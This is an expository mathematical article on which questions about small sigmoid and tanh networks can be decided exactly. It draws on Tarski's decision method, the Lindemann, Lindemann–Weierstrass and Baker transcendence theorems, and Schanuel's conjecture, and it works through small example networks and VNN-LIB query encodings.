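# Exact decision procedures for small sigmoid and tanh networks: which queries they settle and at what size

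## What an exact answer about a sigmoid network requires

An exact decision procedure for a neural network is an algorithm that takes the network and a yes-or-no question about its outputs, always stops, and returns the correct answer. Such procedures exist for some questions about sigmoid and tanh networks. For others, the only known methods are procedures that always stop if an unproved conjecture holds, or methods that answer up to a tolerance. Which case applies depends on problems about the number e and its powers, some settled in the nineteenth century and some still open.

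### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a fixed number (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. Each later hidden layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines the output layer as one more weighted sum with no activation, and requires all weights and biases to be rational (fractions of whole numbers). Finite floating-point weights and biases always meet this requirement, because each is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two.

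The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 1/2 at z = 0. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, we can turn a tanh neuron into a sigmoid neuron by doubling its incoming weights and bias and adjusting the weights and bias that come after it, so it is enough to discuss σ.

Take a small made-up network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

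h₁ = σ(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = σ(x₁ + x₂), y = 3h₁ − h₂.

A query is a question about whether some input in a given set makes the output satisfy a given condition. For example, can y exceed 1.4 when x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1? It can, because at the input (1, 0) both neurons receive 1 and y = 2σ(1) ≈ 1.462. Safety claims are usually about every input, such as "y stays below 1.5 for every input in the square". This claim is true if the answer to the query "can y be 1.5 or more for some input in the square?" is no.

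The network is simple enough that we can find its maximum by hand. Raising x₂ lowers h₁ and raises h₂, and both changes lower y, so y is largest at x₂ = 0. Both neurons then receive x₁, the output is 2σ(x₁), and the largest value on the square is 2σ(1) = 2e/(1 + e) = 1.46211715726… Answering any query of the form "can y reach c?" then only requires comparing c with this number.

### Exact answers and tolerances

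If c = 1.4621171573, the exact answer is no, by a margin of about 4 parts in 10¹¹. A method with tolerance ε decides a looser question. Isac and colleagues, who use a threshold of 0, replace "does the output reach 0?" with "does it reach −ε?" With ε = 0.001, the answer to the looser question about the example is yes. This is consistent with the exact answer because the questions differ, but it does not settle the original question. Isac and colleagues also state that an exact method must be sound, meaning that its answers are always correct, and complete, meaning that it terminates on every query.

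Few people need this kind of exactness. An engineer would not consider a controller safe if its output stayed below a limit by only 4 parts in 10¹¹. A computer running the network also rounds its arithmetic, so it evaluates a slightly different function from the one defined on paper. Numerical verifiers, which bound the output by approximation, also handle far larger networks.

An exact answer can still be useful to someone who certifies a very small controller and wants a proof about the function itself that does not rest on a chosen tolerance. Part of this theory arose in control. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on verifying physical systems steered by neural networks, also studies whether questions about sigmoid networks are decidable. Developers of numerical verifiers can use small queries with exactly known answers as test cases, especially those where the output just touches the threshold.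 Theorists are interested in which questions have an algorithm.

### Real arithmetic, with and without the exponential function

Without the exponential function there would be no difficulty in principle. The logician Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers that can be written with addition, multiplication, =, <, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". He obtained it in 1930, according to a review printed under the title of his monograph, *A decision method for elementary algebra and geometry* (1953), though the RAND Corporation printed the full development, privately, only in 1948. In *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (reprinted 1998), Tarski requires a decision method to settle any given sentence of the class in finitely many steps. Hourya Sinaceur's edition of Tarski's *Address at the Princeton University Bicentennial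 Conference on Problems of Mathematics* (2000) includes his remark, from a text he submitted in 1939, that one could construct a machine to solve every problem of this elementary algebra.

Tarski's method, quantifier elimination, rewrites a statement as an equivalent one without "there exists" or "for all". For example, "there exists a real x with x² + bx + c = 0" holds exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. Tarski showed that an algorithm can do this for every formula of real arithmetic. This works because a nonzero polynomial in x has finitely many real roots and keeps one sign between neighbouring roots. Repeated division with remainder, with a split into cases, gives the number of roots and the signs of other polynomials at them from the coefficients alone. Once every variable has been eliminated, only comparisons between whole numbers remain. Swan's *Tarski's Principle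 and the Elimination of Quantifiers* gives a constructive proof that uses only ordinary algebra.

A sigmoid network cannot be expressed in this language, because σ contains e^z. Tarski asked whether there would still be a decision method after adding the exponential function. Quantifier elimination fails once it is added. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field*, trace this failure to a counterexample by Osgood. As a partial replacement, they cite Alex Wilkie's 1996 proof that every formula with exponentials is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are a single block of "there exists" at the front. Wilkie's theorem does not supply an algorithm for deciding these formulas.

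Tarski's question is still open. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists its status as unknown, and Berarducci and Gallinaro's June 2026 proof of decidability again assumes a conjecture. The question matters for networks because Isac and colleagues proved it equivalent to the general verification problem for networks that may also use ReLU and the logarithmic NLReLU activation.

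### Why ties are the obstacle

Comparing exponentials can be difficult even though they are easy to compute. A real number is computable if some program, given n, returns a fraction within 2^(−n) of it. Every number that a sigmoid network with rational weights produces from a rational input is computable. To find the sign of such a number, one runs the program for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the fraction is further from zero than its possible error. In the example, the number is 2σ(1) − 1.4621171573, and about eleven decimal places are enough to show that it is negative.

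If the number is exactly zero, refining the approximation never ends. Fifty digits show only that the number is smaller than 10^(−50), so it could be zero or 10^(−60). Such a case is a tie, meaning that two compared quantities are equal, which no finite precision can show. Ties can arise even in small networks. If the allowed range of x₁ in the example changes from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], the maximum of y becomes 2σ(0), which is exactly 1. A program that only refines approximations then runs forever on the query "Can y exceed 1?"

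Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti explain in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial is positive, negative or zero at arbitrary computable numbers, given only programs for those numbers. An exact procedure therefore needs more information about its numbers than a way to approximate them.

We have such knowledge for algebraic numbers. A number is algebraic if it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, as √2 is a root of x² − 2; otherwise it is transcendental. Matching digits only suggest that √2 + √3 equals √(5 + 2√6), but squaring the left side gives 5 + 2√6, which proves it. A more mechanical method works whenever one can compute a gap, meaning a whole number t such that the quantity in question is either zero or larger than 1/t in absolute value. One approximates the quantity with an error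 below 1/(2t). If the approximation is at most 1/(2t) in absolute value, the quantity is zero; otherwise the approximation has the correct sign. Such gaps are computable for algebraic numbers, and Tarski's arithmetic produces only algebraic numbers when it starts from rational ones, but exponentials require a theorem about e.

### The theorems that recognise ties

Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that e^a is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic number a. The case a = 1 covers the example network. If the network's maximum on the unit square, 2e/(1 + e), were equal to a rational threshold c, then e would equal c/(2 − c), which is rational, but e is transcendental. No rational threshold equals the maximum, so the digit-by-digit comparison always stops, however close c is to the maximum.

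The same theorem handles several neurons at once, provided that each receives a rational number. Let the neurons receive 1/2 and 1/3 (the numbers are chosen for illustration), and ask whether σ(1/2) + σ(1/3) = 6/5. Put t = e^(1/6), so that e^(1/2) = t³ and e^(1/3) = t². Clearing the denominators turns the equation into

4t⁵ − t³ − t² − 6 = 0.

By Lindemann's theorem, t is transcendental, so it is not a root of this or any other nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. The two sides therefore differ, and a few digits show that the sum, about 1.205, is larger. For σ(1/2) + σ(−1/2) = 1, the same substitution makes every term cancel, leaving 0 = 0, which proves a tie. If any terms remain after simplifying, the two sides differ, and computing digits will eventually show which is larger.

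The condition that a be algebraic matters because σ(z) can equal a rational threshold when z is the logarithm of a rational number. For example, ln 2 is transcendental, and σ(ln 2) is exactly 2/3 because e^(ln 2) = 2.

Lindemann's theorem is too weak when the exponents are algebraic but not all multiples of one number. Suppose one neuron receives 1 and another √2, as can happen when the inputs range over a disc instead of a square. Both e and e^√2 are transcendental, but that alone does not exclude a relation between them (e and 3 − e are both transcendental and add up to 3). The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem closes this gap. Let a₁, …, aₙ be algebraic numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, which means that no sum of rational multiples of them is zero unless all the multipliers are zero. Then e^(a₁), …, e^(aₙ) are algebraically independent: no nonzero polynomial in n variables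 with rational coefficients vanishes at them. The numbers 1 and √2 meet the condition because √2 is irrational. Write A = e and B = e^√2. If σ(1) + σ(√2) equalled a rational c, clearing denominators would give

(2 − c)AB + (1 − c)(A + B) − c = 0,

and since 2 − c, 1 − c and c cannot all be zero, that is a forbidden relation. The sum is about 1.535488, and comparing it with any rational number takes finitely many digits.

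### Schanuel's conjecture

Both theorems require algebraic exponents, and a second hidden layer breaks that requirement. If another sigmoid neuron takes σ(1) as input, its exponent is σ(1) itself, which is transcendental, so neither theorem rules out that σ(σ(1)) equals a rational threshold. Comparing it with 0.675 is easy in practice, because the value is about 0.67504 and five digits are enough. But there is no guarantee that the comparison will stop for every rational threshold.

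Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s, would supply it. According to the conjecture, if n numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers formed by them and their exponentials are algebraically independent. Roughly, the only algebraic relations among exponentials are those forced by the law e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. When the original n numbers are algebraic, the n exponentials must be the independent ones, which is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem. In the two-layer example, the conjecture applies to 1 and s = σ(1), so at least two of 1, s, e and e^s would be algebraically independent. Since 1 is algebraic, and s and e determine each other by an algebraic formula, e^s would have to be transcendental. Then σ(s) would be transcendental too, and could not equal a rational threshold.

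Most specialists believe the conjecture, and nobody seems close to a proof. It would imply that e and π are algebraically independent, but nobody has yet proved even that e + π is irrational, according to nLab's *Schanuel's conjecture*.

Angus Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, the answer to Tarski's question is yes, and real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues stress in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that the algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops. Any answer it gives is correct even if the conjecture is false, but the computation might then never end. A procedure is conditional in this sense if the proof that it always stops relies on an unproved assumption, and unconditional if the proof needs no such assumption.

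Macintyre and Wilkie also identified how much of the conjecture the algorithm needs. Decidability is equivalent to being able to compute a gap, as in the algebraic case. Given a suitable system of equations between exponential polynomials and one further exponential polynomial g, the task is to find a t such that, at every nonsingular solution of the system, g is either zero or larger than 1/t in absolute value. Such a t always exists, by a theorem of Khovanskii, but no known algorithm finds it, so Tarski's question comes down to deciding whether such expressions are exactly zero.

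A particular query may need much less than this. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti observe that researchers in several fields, including neural network verification, have used the Macintyre–Wilkie result as a black box, and that some of these problems do not need its full strength. They themselves removed Schanuel's conjecture from the decidability proof for a problem about risk in stochastic games. To do the same for a sigmoid network, one has to write out the query and see which numbers must be compared to answer it.

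## Writing the query as a formula and checking which procedure covers it

The example network used so far has whole-number weights and no biases, so its formula would hide most of the work. Here is another made-up network with the same shape and less convenient numbers:

h₁ = σ(x₁/2 − x₂ + 1/4), h₂ = σ(x₁/3 + x₂), y = 3h₁ − h₂.

The query is whether y can exceed 1.4 when x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1. (It can, since y ≈ 1.455 at the input (1, 0).)

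### From the network to a formula

Verification tools share a language for such queries, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines its current version. A query is a list of assertions that use addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". The solver must determine whether some input makes all of them true. Assertions can contain inputs, outputs and the values of hidden neurons. The query's writer can give its numbers the type "real", which lets the solver ignore the rounding in the running program. Exact procedures answer queries of this type.

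The network itself sits in a separate file, so the first step is to write its neurons as equations. For a neuron with output h and weighted sum z, the equation is

h·(1 + e^(−z)) = 1.

The bracket is never zero, so the equation fixes h completely. Isac and colleagues use the equivalent form (e^z + 1)·h = e^z, and for a tanh neuron (e^z + e^(−z))·h = e^z − e^(−z). The query about the example now asks whether there are real numbers x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂ with

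0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,
h₁·(1 + e^(−x₁/2 + x₂ − 1/4)) = 1,
h₂·(1 + e^(−x₁/3 − x₂)) = 1,
3h₁ − h₂ > 7/5.

This works for a network of any depth, because the input to each later neuron is a weighted sum of earlier h's. Macintyre and Wilkie's conditional algorithm applies to this formula directly. An unconditional procedure needs a formula with fewer exponentials. For one hidden layer, two more steps remove all exponentials except powers of a single constant.

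### Clearing the fractions and collecting the constants

Let D be a common denominator of the weights in the hidden layer. In the example D = 6, and the two weighted sums are

3·(x₁/6) − 6·(x₂/6) + 1/4 and 2·(x₁/6) + 6·(x₂/6).

Both z₁ and z₂ are integer combinations of the numbers x_j/D plus a rational bias. Setting u_j = e^(x_j/D) turns sums in the exponent into products, so e^(z₁) = e^(1/4)·u₁³/u₂⁶ and e^(z₂) = u₁²u₂⁶. Every positive u_j comes from exactly one real x_j, so "there exist real x₁, x₂" can be replaced by "there exist positive u₁, u₂".

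*Verisig* uses the same substitution but takes D to be the product of all the denominators. The least common multiple is better because a larger D raises the degree of the polynomials. Even so, D can be enormous for a trained network. For instance, the double-precision number closest to 0.1 is a fraction with denominator 2⁵⁵. Rounding the weights to a few binary digits makes D small, but the answer then applies to the rounded network.

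The remaining exponentials are constants. The bias gives e^(1/4), and the bound x_j ≤ 1 turns into u_j ≤ e^(1/6). Let M be a common denominator of all these exponents, here 12, and put t = e^(1/M). Then e^(1/4) = t³ and e^(1/6) = t². After multiplying out the negative powers, the query asks for positive u₁, u₂ and real h₁, h₂ with

1 ≤ u₁ ≤ t², 1 ≤ u₂ ≤ t²,
h₁·(t³u₁³ + u₂⁶) = t³u₁³,
h₂·(1 + u₁²u₂⁶) = u₁²u₂⁶,
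3h₁ − h₂ > 7/5.

This is Tarski's real arithmetic with one extra constant. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti treat such a constant as a free variable during quantifier elimination, then compute the signs of the resulting polynomials at the constant's actual value. For a transcendental number like t, this sign computation always terminates.

The input set can be any region defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, not only a box. For example, 2x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 1 becomes u₁²/u₂³ ≤ e^(1/6), or u₁² ≤ t²u₂³. Any such inequality can be converted this way after it is scaled to have whole-number coefficients, provided that M is also a multiple of the denominator of c/D, where c is the right-hand side after scaling.

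Keeping t matters because *Verisig*'s theorem for one hidden layer has no such constant. The theorem requires e^b to be rational for every bias b, and e^(α/D) to be rational for every bound α of the input box. By Lindemann's theorem, a rational b or α meets this requirement only if it is zero. So, read literally, the theorem covers a network with rational biases on a box with rational bounds only if every bias is zero and the box is the single point 0. *Verisig* calls its assumption mild because arbitrarily small changes to the parameters can satisfy it. But the answer then applies to the changed network, and at a tie it can differ from the answer for the original.

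### Hidden layers and a final activation

The number of hidden layers is the first thing to check. With two or more, h's appear in exponents, where the substitution cannot remove them. Only conditional procedures are known for these networks in general.

Before counting, it is worth trying to remove an activation at the output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a common design for choosing between two classes, in which the output is σ(v) for some weighted sum v and the class depends on whether σ(v) exceeds a threshold γ. Since σ is increasing,

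σ(v) > γ exactly when v > ln(γ/(1 − γ)).

For γ = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0, so the final sigmoid disappears and a classifier with one hidden layer stays in the one-layer case. A final tanh also disappears when the threshold is 0. Softmax, which turns outputs v₁, …, vₙ into probabilities e^(v_i)/(e^(v₁) + … + e^(vₙ)), disappears as long as the query is only about which class has the highest probability.

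With γ = 0.9 the query compares v with ln 9. The largest value of v is usually an expression in t, and without Schanuel's conjecture nobody can rule out a tie between such an expression and ln 9. A tie can be ruled out without the conjecture when every bias and every bound on the inputs has the form ln(q) with q a positive rational, which includes zero. A network without biases on the set of all non-negative inputs is an example. All the constants in the formula are then algebraic, and so are the ends of the range of v. Since ln 9 is transcendental, it cannot equal either end, and the comparison always terminates. This argument is elementary and not drawn from a published source.

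### Input directions

A network with many inputs can sometimes be rewritten as a network with one. For example, if the hidden neurons are σ(x₁ + 2x₂) and σ(3x₁ + 6x₂ − 1), both depend only on s = x₁ + 2x₂, so we can replace them with σ(s) and σ(3s − 1), and the unit square with the interval 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. A query that restricts the inputs to the line segment between two given points also reduces to one input.

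In general, the number of directions is the number of linearly independent weight vectors in the hidden layer. This section's example has two, (1/2, −1) and (1/3, 1). Most trained networks have as many directions as they have inputs or hidden neurons, whichever is smaller.

### Mixed and unmixed queries

Replacing x_j by u_j removes the exponentials only if x_j occurs nowhere else in a form that the substitution cannot handle. In an unmixed query, only linear inequalities with rational coefficients restrict the inputs, and the output condition is polynomial and does not contain the inputs. Any other query is mixed. If the example allowed the unit disc instead of the square, the condition x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 would become

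36·((ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)²) ≤ 1,

so getting rid of the exponentials would only have brought in logarithms.

For a VNN-LIB query, one can check this one comparison at a time. An "or" splits the query into several queries that one can check separately. The output h of a hidden neuron may appear in any polynomial condition. Its weighted sum z is a combination of inputs, so z ≤ 2 is allowed, but z ≤ y makes the query mixed.

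Many standard queries are unmixed for one hidden layer. The simplest is robustness on a box, which is violated if some input in the box takes the output outside its permitted range. Another is whether a classifier always chooses class 1. This takes one query for each other class k, to check whether some input gives y_k ≥ y₁ (or y_k > y₁ if ties go to class 1).

Other properties compare two runs of a network. To test whether the output can fall when x₁ rises, we add a second copy of the network with inputs x′, require x′₁ ≥ x₁ and x′_j = x_j for all other j, and check whether y′ < y is possible. The inputs of both copies occur only in linear conditions, and the final comparison contains only outputs, so the query is unmixed. Two copies can also express ℓ∞ sensitivity, which is whether the outputs can differ by more than δ when no input differs by more than ε. To check whether two networks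 are equivalent, we give both the same inputs and check whether their outputs can differ. VNN-LIB has a declaration for two copies of one network, which lets solvers reuse bounds from one copy on the other. For an exact procedure, the second copy adds variables, so a network with n inputs needs n + 1 input variables for monotonicity and 2n for sensitivity.

Bollig also writes robustness in Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences) as a formula with only linear conditions on the inputs, so it is unmixed too. The same is true of his fairness property, which requires that two people who differ only in sensitive features receive the same decision. His specification that a network computes the maximum of its inputs is mixed because it compares the output with the inputs.

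The query "Can the output exceed the input?" is mixed for the same reason. A skip connection, which adds an input directly to the output as in y = h₁ + x₁, makes even a plain threshold query mixed.

A Euclidean ball is mixed as well, but this can be avoided in two ways. If all the neurons depend on one direction, the ball only restricts that direction to an interval. On the unit disc, for example, s = x₁ + 2x₂ runs from −√5 to √5, and the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem covers these algebraic bounds. If they depend on more directions, the disc can be placed between two polygons with rational corners, one outside it and one inside. A "no" on the outer polygon or a "yes" on the inner one answers the query for the disc. Otherwise, closer polygons may help, but at a tie they may never settle it.

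Closed loops, in which a network steers a physical system and then receives the resulting state as its next input, are harder. One case study in *Verisig* is a car that has to climb a hill. In each step, its velocity v changes to v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p), where u is the network's output and p is the car's position. Whether the new velocity is positive depends on both the output u and the inputs p and v, so the query is mixed after a single step. From the second step on, the network's inputs depend on its earlier output, which has the same effect as adding hidden layers. The cosine is also a problem because real arithmetic with exponentials doesn't include it.

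### Biases and thresholds

In an unmixed query with one hidden layer, decidability does not depend on whether the biases are zero, rational or log-rational. A rational bias contributes a power of t, and a log-rational one contributes a rational number.

Which procedure covers a mixed query with one input direction depends on the kind of bias. *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (2019) states a theorem of McCallum and Weispfenning about formulas that contain e^s for only one variable s and begin with "there exists s" or "for all s". Any number of other variables may occur in polynomials, and all coefficients must be rational. The theorem shows, without relying on any conjecture, that every such formula is decidable. According to Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, the program Redlog implements the procedure.

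Log-rational biases, including zero, fit this form because e^b is then rational. A bias of 1/4 does not, because it adds the constant e^(1/4). Shifting the input sometimes removes the biases. For example, setting x′ = x + 1/2 turns the neurons σ(2x + 1) and σ(4x + 2) into σ(2x′) and σ(4x′). No shift makes both biases zero for σ(x) and σ(x + 1). Training produces floating-point biases, which are rational, and a rational bias is log-rational only if it is zero. In practice, the check is therefore whether all the biases are zero or a single shift can make them zero.

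The thresholds should also be rational, because a threshold such as ln 9 causes the same difficulty as a final sigmoid with γ = 0.9.

The table assumes rational weights and, except where it says otherwise, rational thresholds and no activation at the output.

| Hidden layers | Input directions | Query | Biases and input bounds | Procedure | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a single neuron | One | Unmixed | Rational or log-rational | Unconditional | Deciding queries about a single neuron |
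| One | One | Unmixed | Rational or log-rational | Unconditional | One-input networks and straight lines through larger networks |
| One | One | Mixed | Rational bounds; biases zero, log-rational or removable by one shift | Unconditional | One-input queries in which the input itself appears |
| One | One | Mixed | Rational bounds; other rational biases | Conditional in general | Queries for which only conditional procedures are known |
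| One | Several | Unmixed | Rational or log-rational | Unconditional | One hidden layer with several inputs |
| One | Several | Mixed | Any of these | Conditional in general | Queries for which only conditional procedures are known |
| One, then a final sigmoid with a rational threshold other than 1/2 | Any number | Otherwise unmixed | Rational or log-rational | Conditional in general; unconditional if all are zero or log-rational | Queries for which only conditional procedures are known |
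| Two or more | Any number | Either | Any of these | Conditional in general | Queries for which only conditional procedures are known |

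## Deciding queries about a single neuron

A single sigmoid neuron h = σ(w·x + b) is a logistic regression model. Here x is the input vector, w is the weight vector, and w·x is their dot product. The simplest query is whether h can reach a rational threshold τ. Answering it takes a linear program and one comparison with a logarithm.

### One threshold

The step that removed a final sigmoid also works here. For τ strictly between 0 and 1,

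σ(w·x + b) ≥ τ exactly when w·x + b ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

The right-hand side is σ⁻¹(τ), the logit of τ. For tanh, Isac and colleagues give the inverse as ½·ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)), with τ between −1 and 1. With an output layer y = a·h + c, the query y ≥ t is still a threshold on h. It becomes h ≥ (t − c)/a for positive a and h ≤ (t − c)/a for negative a.

Suppose the inputs range over a polytope, meaning a bounded region defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. The pre-activation, w·x + b, then reaches its maximum m at a corner of the polytope. Each corner solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so m is rational, and linear programming in exact arithmetic finds it. The last step is to check whether m ≥ ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

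If the two sides were equal, e^m would be the rational number τ/(1 − τ). By Lindemann's theorem, that can happen only when m = 0, which makes τ = 1/2. So when τ = 1/2, the sign of m answers the query. For every other τ, the two sides differ, and computing enough digits of each shows which is larger.

For example, the pre-activation of σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) on the unit square is largest at the corner (1, 0), where it is 2.5, and σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92414. To check the threshold 0.924 without rounding σ, we compare e^2.5 ≈ 12.182 with 0.924/0.076 = 231/19 ≈ 12.158. The exponential is larger, so the neuron can reach 0.924. For 0.925 the fraction is 37/3 ≈ 12.333, which is larger than the exponential, so the neuron cannot reach 0.925.

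A few digits are nearly always enough, but guaranteed bounds on the number of digits can be enormous. For example, Masser (2020), in *Alan Baker*, quotes an early result of the number theorist Alan Baker that every fraction p/q differs from ln(1 + 10⁻¹²) by at least 10^(−121506)/q^2.1. For a neuron, this covers the threshold τ with τ/(1 − τ) = 1 + 10⁻¹², where τ is just above 1/2. The procedure does not need such a bound, because it has already ruled out a tie.

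The method needs only small changes for other input sets and conditions. If the region is unbounded and the pre-activation can grow without limit, the neuron reaches every τ below 1. If some of the region's inequalities are strict, the maximum may lie on an excluded edge, which matters only when τ = 1/2. The condition on h can also be any polynomial inequality, such as h² − h + 1/5 ≤ 0, which holds when h is between (5 − √5)/10 and (5 + √5)/10. These thresholds are irrational but algebraic, so Lindemann's theorem still excludes a tie unless the pre-activation is 0. The method therefore settles every unmixed query about one neuron.

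### Several neurons with separate thresholds

Some classifiers can assign several labels to the same input, each with its own neuron and threshold. A developer may want to know whether two contradictory labels can appear together. Each condition h_i ≥ τ_i is again a linear inequality in the inputs, with a logarithm as its constant. Comparing two neurons is even simpler, since h₁ ≥ h₂ holds exactly when the first pre-activation is at least as large as the second.

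Some of the constants are now irrational, so an ordinary linear programming solver cannot handle them exactly. Fourier–Motzkin elimination can keep them as symbols. It removes one input at a time by requiring every lower bound on that input to be at most every upper bound. Once all inputs are removed, only inequalities between constants remain.

Take three neurons with two inputs (the numbers are chosen for illustration):

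- σ(x₁) ≥ 2/3, which means x₁ ≥ ln 2
- σ(x₂) ≥ 3/4, which means x₂ ≥ ln 3
- σ(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 6/7, which means x₁ + x₂ ≤ ln 6

Eliminating x₁ gives ln 2 ≤ ln 6 − x₂, and eliminating x₂ then gives ln 2 + ln 3 ≤ ln 6. The two sides are equal, so exactly one input, (ln 2, ln 3), meets all three conditions. If the third condition were strict, no input would meet all three.

In general, each remaining inequality asks for the sign of

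β₀ + β₁ ln q₁ + … + βₙ ln qₙ,

where the q_i are the fractions τ_i/(1 − τ_i). The biases and the bounds of the input region contribute to β₀. To recognise a tie, we factor each q_i into primes and collect the coefficient of each prime's logarithm. In the example, ln 2 and ln 3 both end up with coefficient 0.

When all the coefficients are rational, a sum with any nonzero coefficient is nonzero. Multiplying the sum by a common denominator makes the coefficients integers, and combining the logarithms then gives N + ln Q, with N an integer and Q a positive rational. If this were zero, e^(−N) would equal Q, so N = 0 by Lindemann's theorem, and Q = 1. Because prime factorisation is unique, every prime would then have exponent 0 in Q, so all the coefficients would be zero. This argument is an elementary derivation, not taken from a published proof. It shows that Lindemann's theorem is enough to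 recognise these ties in networks with rational weights and rational input regions.

### What Baker's theorem adds

Irrational coefficients appear when someone fixes a weight at exactly √2, or when the input region is a square rotated by 30 degrees, whose sides have slopes involving √3. For example, with a weight of √2, we might ask whether some x satisfies σ(x) ≥ 2/3 and σ(√2·x) ≤ 8/11. Such an x exists exactly when √2·ln 2 ≤ ln(8/3). The two sides are about 0.98026 and 0.98083, so it does exist. But the logarithms no longer combine into the logarithm of a rational number, so the argument above could not have ruled out a tie in advance.

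Baker proved the theorem that does this, in a series of papers from 1966 to 1968. Let α₁, …, αₙ be positive algebraic numbers whose logarithms are linearly independent over the rationals. Then

β₀ + β₁ ln α₁ + … + βₙ ln αₙ ≠ 0

for all algebraic numbers β₀, …, βₙ that are not all zero. (The full theorem also covers complex logarithms.) The logarithms of different primes meet the condition, so the test by prime factors remains correct with algebraic coefficients. According to Masser, a theorem of Gelfond and Schneider already handled two logarithms without β₀, which is enough for the √2 example. Nothing was known about two logarithms together with a constant term, and a rational bias supplies just such a term.

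Baker's theorem also has a quantitative form, which is useful even when all the coefficients are rational. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) uses a version for sums b₁ ln α₁ + … + bₙ ln αₙ with whole-number coefficients. For fixed α's, one can compute a constant C such that the sum is either zero or larger than B^(−C) in absolute value, where B is the largest |b_i| plus 2. This gap lets a sign test stop after computing the sum to finite precision, even when the sum is zero.

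If the weights are stored as double-precision numbers, the whole-number coefficients can easily have 16 digits once the denominators are cleared. The fraction Q would then have quadrillions of digits, too many to write down and compare with 1. With Baker's bound, the necessary precision grows only with the number of digits in the coefficients, although C is very large.

Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2013), in *A note on the complexity of comparing succinctly represented integers*, treat equality and order separately. They test whether two products of powers are equal without factoring into primes or using Baker's theorem. Their algorithm finds a common divisor of a base on the left and a base on the right, divides it out of both, and cancels as many powers of it as it can. To check 6 = 2·3, it first takes out 2, which leaves 3 on both sides, and then takes out 3. Nothing is left, so the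 products are equal. Deciding which of two unequal products is larger is much harder, and for that they use a refinement of Baker's bound.

Baker's theorem covers only sums of logarithms. Suppose the inputs must lie in a disc of radius r around the origin, with σ(x₁) ≥ 2/3 and σ(x₂) ≥ 3/4. The closest point to the origin that satisfies the two inequalities is (ln 2, ln 3), so a valid input exists exactly when (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² ≤ r². The left-hand side is about 1.6874, and comparing it with a particular r² is easy unless the two are equal. No known theorem rules out equality for every rational r². Nobody has even proved, for any two algebraic numbers, that their logarithms satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

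### One neuron in a mixed query

The disc causes this difficulty because two neurons with different weights are involved. A query about a single neuron can be decided with any number of inputs and any polynomial conditions on them. Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia (2019), in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, prove this for formulas that begin with "there exist x₁, …, xₙ" and in which the only exponential is e raised to one fixed polynomial in the inputs. They set a new variable z equal to that polynomial and then eliminate the inputs.

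The neuron σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) can serve as an example again. Suppose that moving the input from the origin to x has a cost equal to the squared distance, and we want to know whether the output minus the cost can exceed 0.68:

σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2) − (x₁² + x₂²) > 17/25.

Let z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2, and write y for e^z. The neuron's output is then y/(1 + y). If we forget for a moment that y and z are related, the question is for which pairs (z, y) with y > 0 there are real numbers x₁ and x₂ satisfying

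2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2 = z and y/(1 + y) − (x₁² + x₂²) > 17/25.

This is ordinary real arithmetic, so Tarski's method can eliminate x₁ and x₂. Here we can also do it by hand. For a fixed z, the possible inputs form a straight line, and the point on it closest to the origin has squared distance (z − 1/2)²/5. Suitable inputs therefore exist exactly when the inequality holds with that smallest cost. Clearing the denominators gives

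32y − 68 > 5(1 + y)(2z − 1)².

Substituting e^z back for y leaves the question of whether some real number z satisfies 32e^z − 68 > 5(1 + e^z)(2z − 1)². At z = 1 the left side is about 18.99 and the right side about 18.59, so the answer is yes. The corresponding input, (0.2, −0.1), has squared norm 0.05, and the neuron's output there is σ(1) ≈ 0.7311.

If we raise the threshold from 0.68 to 0.69, the answer becomes no, because the output minus the cost never exceeds about 0.6811. Testing individual values of z cannot prove that the answer is no. The same paper gives an algorithm that decides such questions about z and e^z. The algorithm always stops and does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

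The bias 1/2 caused no problem because we included it in z. It otherwise appears only in the polynomial factor (2z − 1)², where rational numbers are allowed. If we had defined z as 2x₁ − x₂, the exponential would have been e^(1/2)·e^z, which puts the irrational constant e^(1/2) in a formula whose coefficients must be rational. Barbagallo and her coauthors assume integer coefficients in the exponent, but this step also works with fractions, because multiplying the equation for z by a common denominator removes them.

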